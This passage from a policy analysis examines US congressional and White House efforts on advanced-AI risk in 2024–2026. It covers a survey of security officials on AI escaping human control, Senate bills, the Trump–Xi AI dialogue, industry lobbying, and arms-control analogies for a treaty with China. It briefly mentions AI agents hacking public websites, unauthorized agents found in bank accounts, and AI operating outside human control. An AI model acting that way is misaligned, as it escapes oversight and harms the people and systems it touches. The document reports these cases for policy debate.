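A statement this short could attract people who would disagree about almost any law. It did not mention China or explain how anyone would enforce a ban. In that respect it was like the "general support" that fourteen former officials gave to a world without nuclear weapons in 2008. A former chairman of the Joint Chiefs showed by signing that he considered the danger real, but he did not show which agreement he would defend before a Senate committee.

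### A survey of 111 practitioners, 2026

The signers and witnesses may have been unusual. The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed a larger group of security professionals. Between April 30 and July 15, 2026, 111 of the 350 people it invited completed the survey, which had more than 70 questions. Of the respondents, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, and the median respondent had ten years of government experience. They included retired generals, diplomats, intelligence leaders and former under secretaries. Of those with government experience, 47% had worked in the Defense Department.

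| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | 87% said at least 10%; the median was 33% |
| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 26% said at least 10% |
| Should the country put speed or safety first in developing AI? | 38% balanced, 32% safety, 29% speed |
| Should the United States seek arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons? | 61% yes, 10% no, 17% uncertain |
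| How will AI affect the risk of escalation with China? | 54% increase it, 7% reduce it |
| Should only humans decide to use nuclear weapons? | 96% yes |

The first result made the headline of a news story, DiMolfetta's *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (2026). But the respondents disagreed widely, with the middle half of their estimates running from 15% to 75%. The question also left open what losing control means. Someone who pictured a single program escaping its operators would give a higher number than someone who pictured humanity losing power for good. Respondents gave much lower estimates for catastrophe, and most put the chance of human extinction within fifty years below 1%.

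The sample was not representative. The institute found respondents through professional networks and recommendations, and it acknowledges that this probably favored people who already considered AI an important issue. Eighty-five percent of respondents worked on AI's risks or opportunities in their jobs. The Future of Life Institute, which had published the statement on superintelligence, supported the survey. The results show that many experienced security professionals take loss of control seriously, but not how common this view is among officers or officials in general.

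One of the survey's most prominent claims needs correcting. In the foreword, Philip Reiner, the head of the institute, and Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, wrote that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they found acceptable. They based this on 61% of the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions, or about 34 of the 111 respondents. Nine of those 34 put the risk and the acceptable level in the same range. Many of the other respondents had declined to name an acceptable level.

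The survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so respondents' estimates might be higher now.

They were also less confident in agreements than a reader might infer from the 61%. They rated international coordination the least effective of the listed ways to prevent an AI catastrophe, behind testing and technical safeguards. The arms control question was about weapons that use AI, so a respondent could favor a treaty on drones and still oppose any limit on superintelligence.

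### The case for getting there first

Other security specialists accept that advanced AI is dangerous and conclude that the United States should prepare to stop China from building it. Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, studies Asian security at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defense research organization. At an online event, he said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures against a Chinese AGI project, including espionage and military strikes on data centers.

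In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Stokes recommended an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene, but he did not call for an attack. He also wanted the United States to be ready to steal or copy AGI technology if China built it first. He doubted that AGI would automatically bring geopolitical dominance, which weakens the case for a strike. He called for diplomatic channels with China on AI, and thought the prospects had improved since Trump and Xi discussed the subject in Beijing in May 2026.

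Stokes wants to prepare attacks much like those in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected the threat of sabotage to restrain both the United States and China, but Stokes's preparations would restrain only China, which would have little reason to accept that.

Sarah Kreps, one of the three political scientists who developed the idea of a ratification premium, has argued for faster AGI development. In her essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), she argues that it could make relations between the great powers more stable.

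The Pentagon has also chosen to move fast on AI. Its January 2026 strategy, quoted by the Institute for Security and Technology, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment here means how reliably an AI system does what its makers intend. The retired officers who urge caution therefore disagree with their former department.

### Who acts against type

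Few of these messengers clearly took a position that was unexpected for them. By 2023, Kissinger had negotiated with Moscow, opened relations with Beijing and signed five articles about eliminating nuclear weapons, so his proposal to talk to China about AI fit his record. Hendrycks already led an organization that warned about AI. Beall had defense credentials and used hawkish language about China, but his employer's purpose was to persuade Congress to take advanced AI seriously.

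Schmidt comes closer, because in 2021 he led a commission that wanted the country to move as fast as possible on AI, and in 2025 he advised against a national rush to superintelligence. But he still wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, and a skeptic could attribute his advice to his investments in AI companies, which a government program might have pushed aside.

Mullen had the most senior military background and signed the strongest demand. But he had supported restraint before, when he backed New START as chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

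Shanahan is probably the clearest case. He ran Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone video, and was the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. After years of trying to get the military to use more AI, he had no obvious reason to exaggerate its dangers. In the survey's foreword, he and Reiner urged AI companies to expand their capacity for testing instead of putting more resources into the race. But he was asking for safeguards at home and did not call for limits agreed with China.

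Stokes might be more persuasive than any of them on an agreement with Beijing. A senator who suspects that supporters of talks are naive about China could hardly say that about someone who wants to plan strikes on Chinese data centers. His work for Joe Biden when Biden was vice president could still count against him with Republicans.

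## Who carries AI risk in Congress and the White House

### AI as a weapons threat, 2024

In April 2024, four senators made what they called the first proposal in Congress to deal only with extreme risks from AI. Two were Republicans, Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas. The others were Jack Reed of Rhode Island, a Democrat, and Angus King of Maine, an independent who caucused with the Democrats.

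Most later sponsors of AI bills had weaker defense credentials. Reed, a former Army officer, chaired the Armed Services Committee. Senator Angus King served on the same committee and co-chaired the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which planned the country's defense against cyberattacks. *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024), from his office, mentions that post in its first sentence. Romney had publicly opposed New START in 2010.

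In a letter published by Senator Reed's office (2024), the four warned the leaders of a Senate working group on AI that advanced models might help terrorists or hostile governments develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. They cited the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and the commission Eric Schmidt chaired. Their proposed rules would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in one of President Biden's executive orders. A developer would have to notify a federal body before training such a model and get a license before releasing it. The body would review only safeguards against the four kinds of weapons.

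The sponsors also promised to protect America's lead. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Jack Reed's office, Romney said he wanted to act "without hampering American innovation," and Moran wanted companies to keep a competitive edge over adversaries. The letter also said the framework should be a basis for international coordination, but it did not mention talks with China.

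The senators treated AI as a weapons threat, which left out part of the danger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how advanced AI could escape human control, welcomed their framework but asked them to broaden it. MIRI warned in its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) that AI systems could cause a catastrophe even when well-meaning people were using them. That risk is harder to describe in the usual language of national security because it doesn't involve an enemy.

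The working group's own report largely avoided the subject of threats to human life, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024). In December 2024, the four senators and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, turned their framework into a milder bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. A new Commerce Department office would have 90 days to review a model's safeguards and would normally be expected to approve it, according to Hassan's office in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. The bill lapsed a few weeks later when that Congress ended, and Romney retired.

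### Hawley and Blumenthal ask for a vote

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the next major Senate bill in September 2025. Blumenthal sat on the Armed Services Committee. Hawley was better known for attacking technology companies and had written *The Tyranny of Big Tech*.

Under their bill, the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, would test advanced AI and assess the risk of serious incidents. Unlike the 2024 framework, the bill covered loss of control, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

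A year later, the Senate had still not voted on it. In September 2026, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products might threaten human existence. Within about a week, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to demand a vote. In the letter, quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they cited recent cases of AI agents hacking public websites and concluded, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough."

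Hawley told reporters that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted to put "a little more process around it." But House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, said companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium on AI development would mean that "we will lose our edge to China." The bill called for a testing program, not a moratorium. Congress left for the elections without voting on it.

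### Why the Senate talks stalled

Another group of senators seemed closer to an agreement. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was working on a bill with John Thune of South Dakota, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. Within a day, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the senators disagreed about how far the bill should go. By the end of the month, Cruz and Klobuchar told Everett and Gold (2026), for *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said he was "frustrated" that the committee could not take up a bill until after the election.

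One problem was how a federal law would affect state laws. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the talks. She wanted strong federal standards with independent testing, and opposed any weak federal law that would override the states. Republicans stressed that industry should help write the standards.

President Trump made it harder for Republicans to agree to stricter rules. On September 14, he called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a hoax, and wrote that the only control AI needed was a strong and smart president. A Republican who backed strict rules would have contradicted him seven weeks before an election. Thom Tillis of North Carolina objected to the word "hoax," but he was retiring, and he too thought regulation should begin with the industry.

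The negotiators' committees may also have been competing. *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a November *New York Times* report that blamed the slow pace of legislating and disputes over which committee should lead. Such disputes explain the failure in September less well, because Cruz's own committee had the bill and he still could not get an agreement.

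Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, tried a faster route on September 29, when he asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. Cruz objected, according to Warner's office, and one objection was enough to stop it. Warner vowed to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). There was no roll call, so it is impossible to tell whether Warner's standing on intelligence had won over any Republicans.

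### Seventeen Democrats write to Trump

On September 23, just before Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington, seventeen Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland asked Trump to seek a formal agreement with China on AI. According to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), the senators wanted common rules for developing, testing and using advanced models, and asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development. They pointed out that Washington and Moscow had agreed on ways to verify nuclear limits.

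Senator Cantwell and her colleagues wanted similar checks for AI. In passages published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, they called for "technological verification of any agreed upon terms" and argued that unregulated testing and release of AI models threatened national and international infrastructure.

Several signers had defense credentials. Tammy Duckworth of Illinois lost both legs when insurgents shot down the Army helicopter she was flying in Iraq. She and another signer, Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, sat on the Armed Services Committee. But only Democrats had signed the request for a mutual pause, so a Republican who distrusted Beijing could easily dismiss it.

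Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, was meanwhile pressing Trump to restrict China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Mark Beall had told the House in 2025 that the United States should compete hard with China and also be open to an agreement with it. The Democrats made both arguments in September, but in separate appeals, so hawks who liked the chip restrictions could back them without accepting talks about a pause.

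### What Trump and Xi agreed

The Trump-Xi summit produced plans for talks on AI but no limits on it. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments would create a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," to meet by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. Mills (2026) quotes US trade representative Jamieson Greer as confirming "no specific new AI developments" in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*.

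The senators' letter probably had little effect even on this. Washington and Beijing had agreed in May to hold formal talks on AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worked on the incident channel with Chinese officials the weekend before the letter. Trump said at the summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

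In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the two countries would next share methods for testing AI models while continuing to compete, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed a human must be involved in any major military operation.

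Bessent said in an interview that Trump and Xi agreed military AI decisions should involve humans, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If so, their agreement went further than the one Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which said only that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. China's foreign ministry said that Xi wanted to keep AI under human control and that Trump called for cooperation, but it described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

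### Trump as a possible hawk acting against type

Trump has repeatedly said that the United States must beat China in AI and has dismissed warnings of catastrophe. If he asked for binding limits anyway, Republicans would have good reason to think he had seen strong evidence of danger. If the experiment on tax endorsements is a guide, he also influences his supporters more than other Republicans do.

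Trump's reputation as a hawk is less clear when it comes to Xi. He escalated a trade war with China in 2025 but treated Xi with "unusual warmth" during the September visit, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump's signature on a deal might not fully reassure a Republican who worried that he wanted one too much.

The president has moved slightly toward restraint. In May 2026, he postponed an executive order on AI because he feared it would get in the way of America's lead. Less than two weeks later, he signed one that asked companies to voluntarily share advanced models with the government before releasing them.

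On September 29, fifteen days after his post about a hoax, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments for AI companies described in *What's In A Name?* (law firm Arnold & Porter, November 2026). The administration later gave the companies deadlines. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

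Trump seemed unwilling to accept outside auditors in mid-September, but the Accord is still weak evidence that he has acted against type. A president friendly to the industry might well sign a voluntary agreement without having seen any evidence of danger, especially five weeks before an election and while Congress was discussing stricter laws.

He has also continued to oppose international rules. In Shenzhen, he vowed to block any "globalist regulation" of AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026). He called the technology "almost completely good" but conceded it had "some bad elements," which falls well short of the warning that might change a skeptical Republican's mind.

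### Hawks who want to go faster

Republicans with military backgrounds have also used security arguments for moving quickly on AI. In June 2026, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana and Representative Brian Mast of Florida spoke about AI at the Hudson Institute. Banks, a Navy Reserve officer, had served in Afghanistan, where Mast lost both legs clearing bombs for the Army. Mast also chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

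Both described the competition with China in moral terms. *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), a news report of the event reproduced by Senator Jim Banks's office, quotes Banks calling it "a moral race for our country" as well as an economic and military one. Mast argued that even a six-day lead mattered, because the United States could use a new model in that time to find and fix weaknesses in its own systems, which China could exploit first if it were ahead.

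Mast's argument is good when applied to cyberattacks, because a defender who finds a flaw first can fix it. It is less persuasive when applied to AI that its makers cannot control, because the country that builds such AI first is the first exposed to the danger. That country might benefit more from six extra days of testing than from a six-day lead.

Neither man opposed all restrictions. The event was about export controls, which stop American companies from selling their best chips to China. Mast had also offered in January to help the administration modernize nuclear arms control, so he was open to some agreements. Two days before the event, Bessent had said the biggest risk from AI was that China would get ahead. He also argued that China was willing to talk only because the United States was in front. A hawk who holds that view can support both rapid AI development and negotiations, but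 he has no obvious point at which to stop accelerating.

Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota took a more cautious position. A Republican, he chaired the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity and co-chaired the Senate's AI caucus. In a November 17 letter to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, he and Cantwell urged the administration's Super Intelligence Task Force to begin a national effort against AI-enabled cyberattacks (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026).

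Much of what Rounds and Cantwell wanted was more AI, used for defense. Attackers could find flaws in software faster than its owners could repair them, so the senators wanted AI tools to find and fix the flaws first. But they also reported that banks had found unauthorized AI agents in customers' accounts and sometimes could not tell whose agents they were. They asked for standards that would limit what defensive agents could access, with continuous monitoring and audits. Rounds, a Republican defense specialist, was thus asking for restraints on AI systems, although not for anything that would slow their development or require an agreement with China.

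### Critics of technology companies

Some of the best-known advocates of restraint are populists who have long distrusted large companies. In mid-September, Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, appeared at the "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington. Sanders has since called for Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon and Sanders disagree about most things, so their appearance together showed that worry about AI crosses party lines.

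That does not make Sanders and Hawley hawkish messengers. People expect them to criticize big companies, so a colleague who trusts the AI industry learns little when they criticize AI companies too. Their record also doesn't help them answer Johnson's objection that stricter rules would let China win. A senator with that worry would more likely listen to Reed or Warner.

A critic of AI companies can reassure a different audience: people who suspect that any AI law will be written to suit the industry. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who is leaving the House, made that charge after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to campaign for strong AI laws. Massie said technology executives write the rules for their own companies and pay for politicians' campaigns, and that Congress would never "bite the hand that feeds it." Hawley's support for a bill might settle that concern,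 but Warner's knowledge of intelligence matters would not.

Hawley and Blumenthal come closest to combining both kinds of credibility, since Blumenthal serves on the Armed Services Committee. But the pair is poorly suited to persuading Republicans who worry about defense, because Blumenthal, the Democrat, has the defense credentials, while Hawley is the Republican and the company critic.

### Plans for the new Congress

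Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, is one of the defense specialists now asking for limits on AI. She was a CIA analyst and a senior Pentagon official before she ran for Congress. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that she has called for an AI pause and a chip ban. She compares AI to nuclear technology, another dangerous invention that the country learned to limit.

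Slotkin also wants a bipartisan House-Senate committee on AI safety, modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946 to oversee nuclear technology. The new committee would let some members specialize in AI, as the Observer Group did for arms control, and might reduce disputes between existing committees. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, has proposed a Senate committee that could subpoena AI executives. In the House, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who served in the Air Force, has privately pitched a bipartisan select committee to his party's leaders.

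Three of the bills waiting for the new Congress have at least one Republican supporter and try to control advanced AI directly:

- The FRONTIER Act comes from Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The September version would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, which cost it support among safety advocates and some Democrats. The revised version would leave stronger state laws in place and let the government block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Transformer (December 2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*.
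- Lieu's bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut them down.
- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways the developers did not intend. It would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Transformer describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and notes that most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

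Not all sponsors of AI bills want to present AI as a security issue. Trahan said in September that her bill would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, in public view, "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus." That may appeal to people who distrust secrecy, but it gives up some of the advantage Romney and Reed sought in 2024 when they compared AI risks to weapons.

In December, Republican Nathaniel Moran joined two Democrats, George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, to launch the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Beyer has also co-chaired the congressional working group on nuclear arms control, but with other Democrats, while the new caucus at least starts with a Republican. Whitesides said Congress did not have to choose between doing nothing and banning AI. A caucus can give members a place to learn about AI and find cosponsors, though it cannot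 write legislation as a committee can.

Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but to make any of these bills law they will need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

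## Which conditions of the arms control cases hold for AI

In the arms control cases, the hawks who endorsed an agreement usually knew more about weapons than their colleagues, and they had reason to fear a bad deal. Presidents could give them something they wanted in return for their support. Few companies lobbied against the limits, Moscow was willing to sign, and the United States could check much of what Moscow promised. An agreement with China on AI would meet some of these conditions much better than others.

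### Endorsers with something to lose

Many members of Congress would strongly oppose a bad AI agreement. Senator Jim Banks calls the competition with China a moral race, so his colleagues would notice if he endorsed limits on that competition.

A legislator who knows enough is harder to find for AI than for arms control. In 1972, senators mainly wanted to know about Soviet missiles, which Henry Jackson had studied for years. Senators considering an AI agreement would ask whether China would comply and whether advanced AI is dangerous enough to limit at all. Members of the Intelligence and Armed Services committees can get classified briefings on China. But much of the best information about the danger of AI is inside AI companies, where people disagree about how dangerous it is. A hawkish senator would be in the same position as General Shalikashvili, who in the test ban debate could vouch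 for the treaty's military side but not for the physics.

How much a hawk would lose from Chinese cheating depends on what a lead in AI is worth. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in Perry World House's collection on the AGI race, doubts that AGI would let a country destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a first strike or block every missile fired back. Nobody could realistically test such an attack, and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons unpredictably. If Fearon is right, China might grow richer and stronger by cheating but still could not safely invade the United States. A hawk who accepted this could support limits on AI and argue that the US nuclear arsenal would still protect the country if China cheated. But his colleagues would then learn less from his support, because he would have less to lose if he was wrong.

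### AI companies' money

The condition AI most clearly fails is the one about lobbying. Concern about lobbying made Kreps and colleagues wary of applying their argument outside arms control.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by POGO, a government watchdog group. They had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same three months, more than any other large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Meta and Nvidia also lobby on other subjects, so these totals overstate what the companies spent on AI safety rules.

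The industry has put much more into elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million before the midterms to super PACs, which can spend without limit on campaigns, and to groups that hide their donors. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that two networks of super PACs spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a Democratic candidate for the House in New York.

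AI money funds two networks that disagree about regulation. OpenAI's president and its investors funded Leading the Future. Its rival, Public First, says it wants tighter rules, and its donors include Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. The head of an AI safety group therefore exaggerated in telling POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation." Some AI donors could support an agreement, although a company that favors safety testing at home might still oppose a pause negotiated with China.

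The donors probably hoped their spending would achieve more. Most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost their races (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). But Republicans did badly across the country, so we can't tell whether the industry's support hurt them. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Observers he interviewed thought the donors had noticed how unpopular AI had become.

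Companies also had a stake in arms control, but presidents could satisfy many of them with the same promises of spending that satisfied hawks. A shipyard could build the new submarine, and the Y-12 plant in Tennessee could get some of the money promised alongside New START. AI companies would lose business from the limits themselves, and Washington would struggle to make up the loss. The spending promised alongside New START averaged $8.5 billion a year. The Campaign Legal Center reports that, by some measures, the American AI market has already passed $100 billion in revenue this year.

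### A partner in Beijing

Goldfien thinks that ending the current rivalries with China and Russia may take a fairly hawkish Western leader, but that dovish leaders in Beijing or Moscow "could be just as important." Xi Jinping does not face voters, so by Goldfien's reasoning he could sign an AI agreement without first winning over the Chinese public, though it is less clear whether he wants one.

Xi called for measures against AI risks on July 16, 2026, according to *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), an article by Thomas Greminger, director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). In November, Xi told Trump that he wanted AI to stay under human control. Xi gave up little by making these statements, which do not commit China to anything comparable to what Gorbachev accepted. Gorbachev let American inspectors into his country and gave up twice as many missiles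 as Reagan did.

Greminger argues that the two governments need only share a fear of catastrophe, as countries did when they agreed to protect the ozone layer. But no country expected to dominate the others by using the most ozone-depleting chemicals. In July, Trump said of AI that "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period." A leader who believes this may risk an accident even if he fears one.

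China partly meets this condition. It is willing to talk, and its government could probably make Chinese companies comply, but it has not yet shown that it would accept a limit.

### Checking compliance

The contributors to Perry World House's collection broadly agree that traditional arms control is a poor fit for AGI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say this is because AI is in an arms control "dead zone." Nuclear programs need distinctive facilities that serve few other purposes, so inspectors know where to look. Civilian and military AI, however, are deeply intertwined and often work the same way. To check a limit on either, inspectors would have to examine a country's military and economic secrets.

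Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose making military AI recognizable instead of trying to control AI itself. Leading governments and companies would form an "AI cartel" and agree on a standard for distinguishing military systems, using features such as watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies might join because governments would pay more for products that met the standard and companies that stayed out could lose valuable markets.

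The idea is better suited to AI weapons than to superintelligence. A civilian laboratory could build a dangerous system with no military purpose, and labeling it correctly would not make it safer. The cartel would also have political trouble in Washington, where critics such as Thomas Massie already think technology executives write their own rules.

Republicans supported SORT, which risked little, despite its weak verification. A hawk could accept an AI agreement on similar grounds if it only kept humans in charge of nuclear weapons. An agreement that stopped both countries from training more powerful models would require the United States to give up a lead it now has, and a hawk would want to know how anyone would detect a secret project.

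### The votes in January 2027

Democrats will hold 56 seats in the new Senate, counting two members who caucus with them (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*). If all 100 senators vote and the whole Democratic caucus votes in favor, a treaty with China would need 11 of the 44 Republicans to reach the required 67 votes.

The agreement could also go through Congress as an ordinary law, as the SALT I freeze on missile launchers did in 1972. A simple majority can pass a law, but ending debate in the Senate takes 60 votes, and Democrats are four short (Mesa, 2026, *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle*).

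Past votes give a rough idea of how hard these Republicans would be to find. The table applies four earlier rates of Republican support to the new Senate:

| If Republicans voted as they did on | Share in favor | Republican votes out of 44 | Total with 56 Democrats | Treaty (67) | Ending debate on a law (60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1999 | 7% | 3 | 59 | Fails | Fails by one vote |
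| New START, 2010 | 33% | 15 | 71 | Passes | Passes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | 53% | 23 | 79 | Passes | Passes |
| SORT, 2003 | 100% | 44 | 100 | Passes | Passes |

These votes were about other weapons and mostly another country, so they give a range rather than a forecast. Democratic unity is also an assumption. The lowest Democratic support for any treaty with Moscow that came to a vote was 83%, and at that level a treaty would need 21 Republicans. Josh Hawley and Jerry Moran have both sponsored bills on extreme AI risks, but those bills were about American companies. Even if both men and every Democrat supported an agreement with China, a treaty would need nine more Republicans and a law two more.

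Democrats could lower the 60-vote threshold with a simple majority vote. The party is divided over this, according to *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (Greene, 2026), and Chuck Schumer, who kept his post as leader in December, has not committed himself. The president could still veto bills, and *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (Independent Voter News, 2026) suggests that because of the veto, even sweeping changes might make no difference until 2029.

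The veto removes much of the advantage an ordinary law has over a treaty. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so a law that Trump opposed would need the same 11 Republican senators as a treaty, and many House Republicans too. A treaty that Trump opposed would never reach the Senate, because only the president can submit one.

If Trump did want a treaty, the Senate would probably approve it. Each arms agreement with Moscow that a Republican president signed had the support of at least 88% of the Republicans voting. A Democratic president would have more trouble finding 11 Republicans to vote for a treaty, but no Democrat can become president before January 2029, and another Senate election will have taken place by then. Until 2029, a hawk who favors an AI agreement has more to gain by persuading Trump than by persuading undecided senators.

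The four Republicans would matter most if Trump disliked an agreement but would not veto a larger bill to stop it. Congress could then attach its limits to the annual defense bill, as Sam Nunn and Les Aspin tried to do with Soviet aid in 1991.

### What Republicans could get in return

If side payments have to stay within defense, as Kreps and colleagues think, the obvious ones for an AI agreement are money for military AI, tighter chip controls and better data center security, but each could weaken the agreement it helped to pass.

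**Military AI funding** would appeal to senators who worry that the armed forces will fall behind. But it would pay for the chips, engineers and models that also lead toward superintelligence. Forbidden work could continue inside an exempt military program, and China would have reason to suspect that it had. Congress could reduce the problem by funding only uses of existing models, such as finding software flaws, though hawks would probably value that less.

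Chip controls appeal to hawks because they slow China down whether or not it keeps its word. They could also make China less willing to sign an agreement, since signing would mean accepting a permanent disadvantage. If Congress wrote the controls into law, a president could no longer offer to relax them in exchange for inspections. If the controls pushed China to make more of its own chips, Americans would know less about how many it had.

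**Data center security** looks like the safest of the three. In Perry World House's collection, the RAND researcher Karl Mueller notes that most measures to protect AI systems from attack add little offensive power, so they should not alarm a rival much. But a site built to keep out spies may also keep out inspectors, and Mueller warns that a country cannot maximize both protection and openness. An agreement could specify in advance what inspectors may see. Companies might resist tighter security because it slows their work.

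A president could avoid many of these conflicts by copying Nixon and offering weapons that have little to do with the agreement, such as submarines. But those weapons would harm nuclear arms control, just after Trump, Xi and Putin agreed to discuss reducing nuclear risks.

The companies would also want something, and a federal law that overrode state AI rules would be valuable to them. Offering one might bring in Republicans who listen to the companies. But this offer has already lost the FRONTIER Act some Democratic support, and an agreement that needs every Democrat could lose as many Democratic votes as it gained Republican ones.

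### Copying the Observer Group and Nunn-Lugar

Elissa Slotkin proposed a joint committee on AI safety, modeled on one that oversaw domestic atomic energy. A body more like the Observer Group would monitor talks with China. The Senate may not need to create one, because its idle National Security Working Group could monitor the new Super Intelligence Dialogue if the administration consented.

Hawks could then raise objections and say what they wanted in return for their support before there was a text. The record of the 1980s gives little reason to expect much more than that, and Jon Kyl's use of the group against New START shows that access also helps opponents. In AI talks, a dozen senators with early knowledge would also be an obvious target for the industry's lobbyists.

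A more basic difficulty with a Nunn-Lugar program for China is that China, unlike the Soviet Union in 1991, can pay for its own safety measures. Malcolm Wallop objected that aid to the Soviet Union would free Soviet money for other uses, and that objection would be very hard to answer if the recipient were America's main military competitor.

Help other than money is more plausible. Mueller's chapter for Perry World House discusses rewards that might make an attack on American AI projects less attractive to a rival. His examples include technology exchanges between American and Chinese companies, more openness about American intentions, and deliberately leaving American AI facilities vulnerable. A hawk is unlikely to endorse the last. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as the recipient behaves well, which is roughly what the annual certification for Nunn-Lugar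 was meant to ensure.

The closest current prospect is the plan Scott Bessent described in November for the two countries to share methods of testing AI models. It would cost little, and each country would be safer if the other found a dangerous flaw before releasing a model. But shared technology can also make a rival more capable, as Mueller warns. The benefits would also be hard to show, because a senator defending the plan could point only to accidents that had not happened, whereas Richard Lugar could defend his program with a count of destroyed silos.

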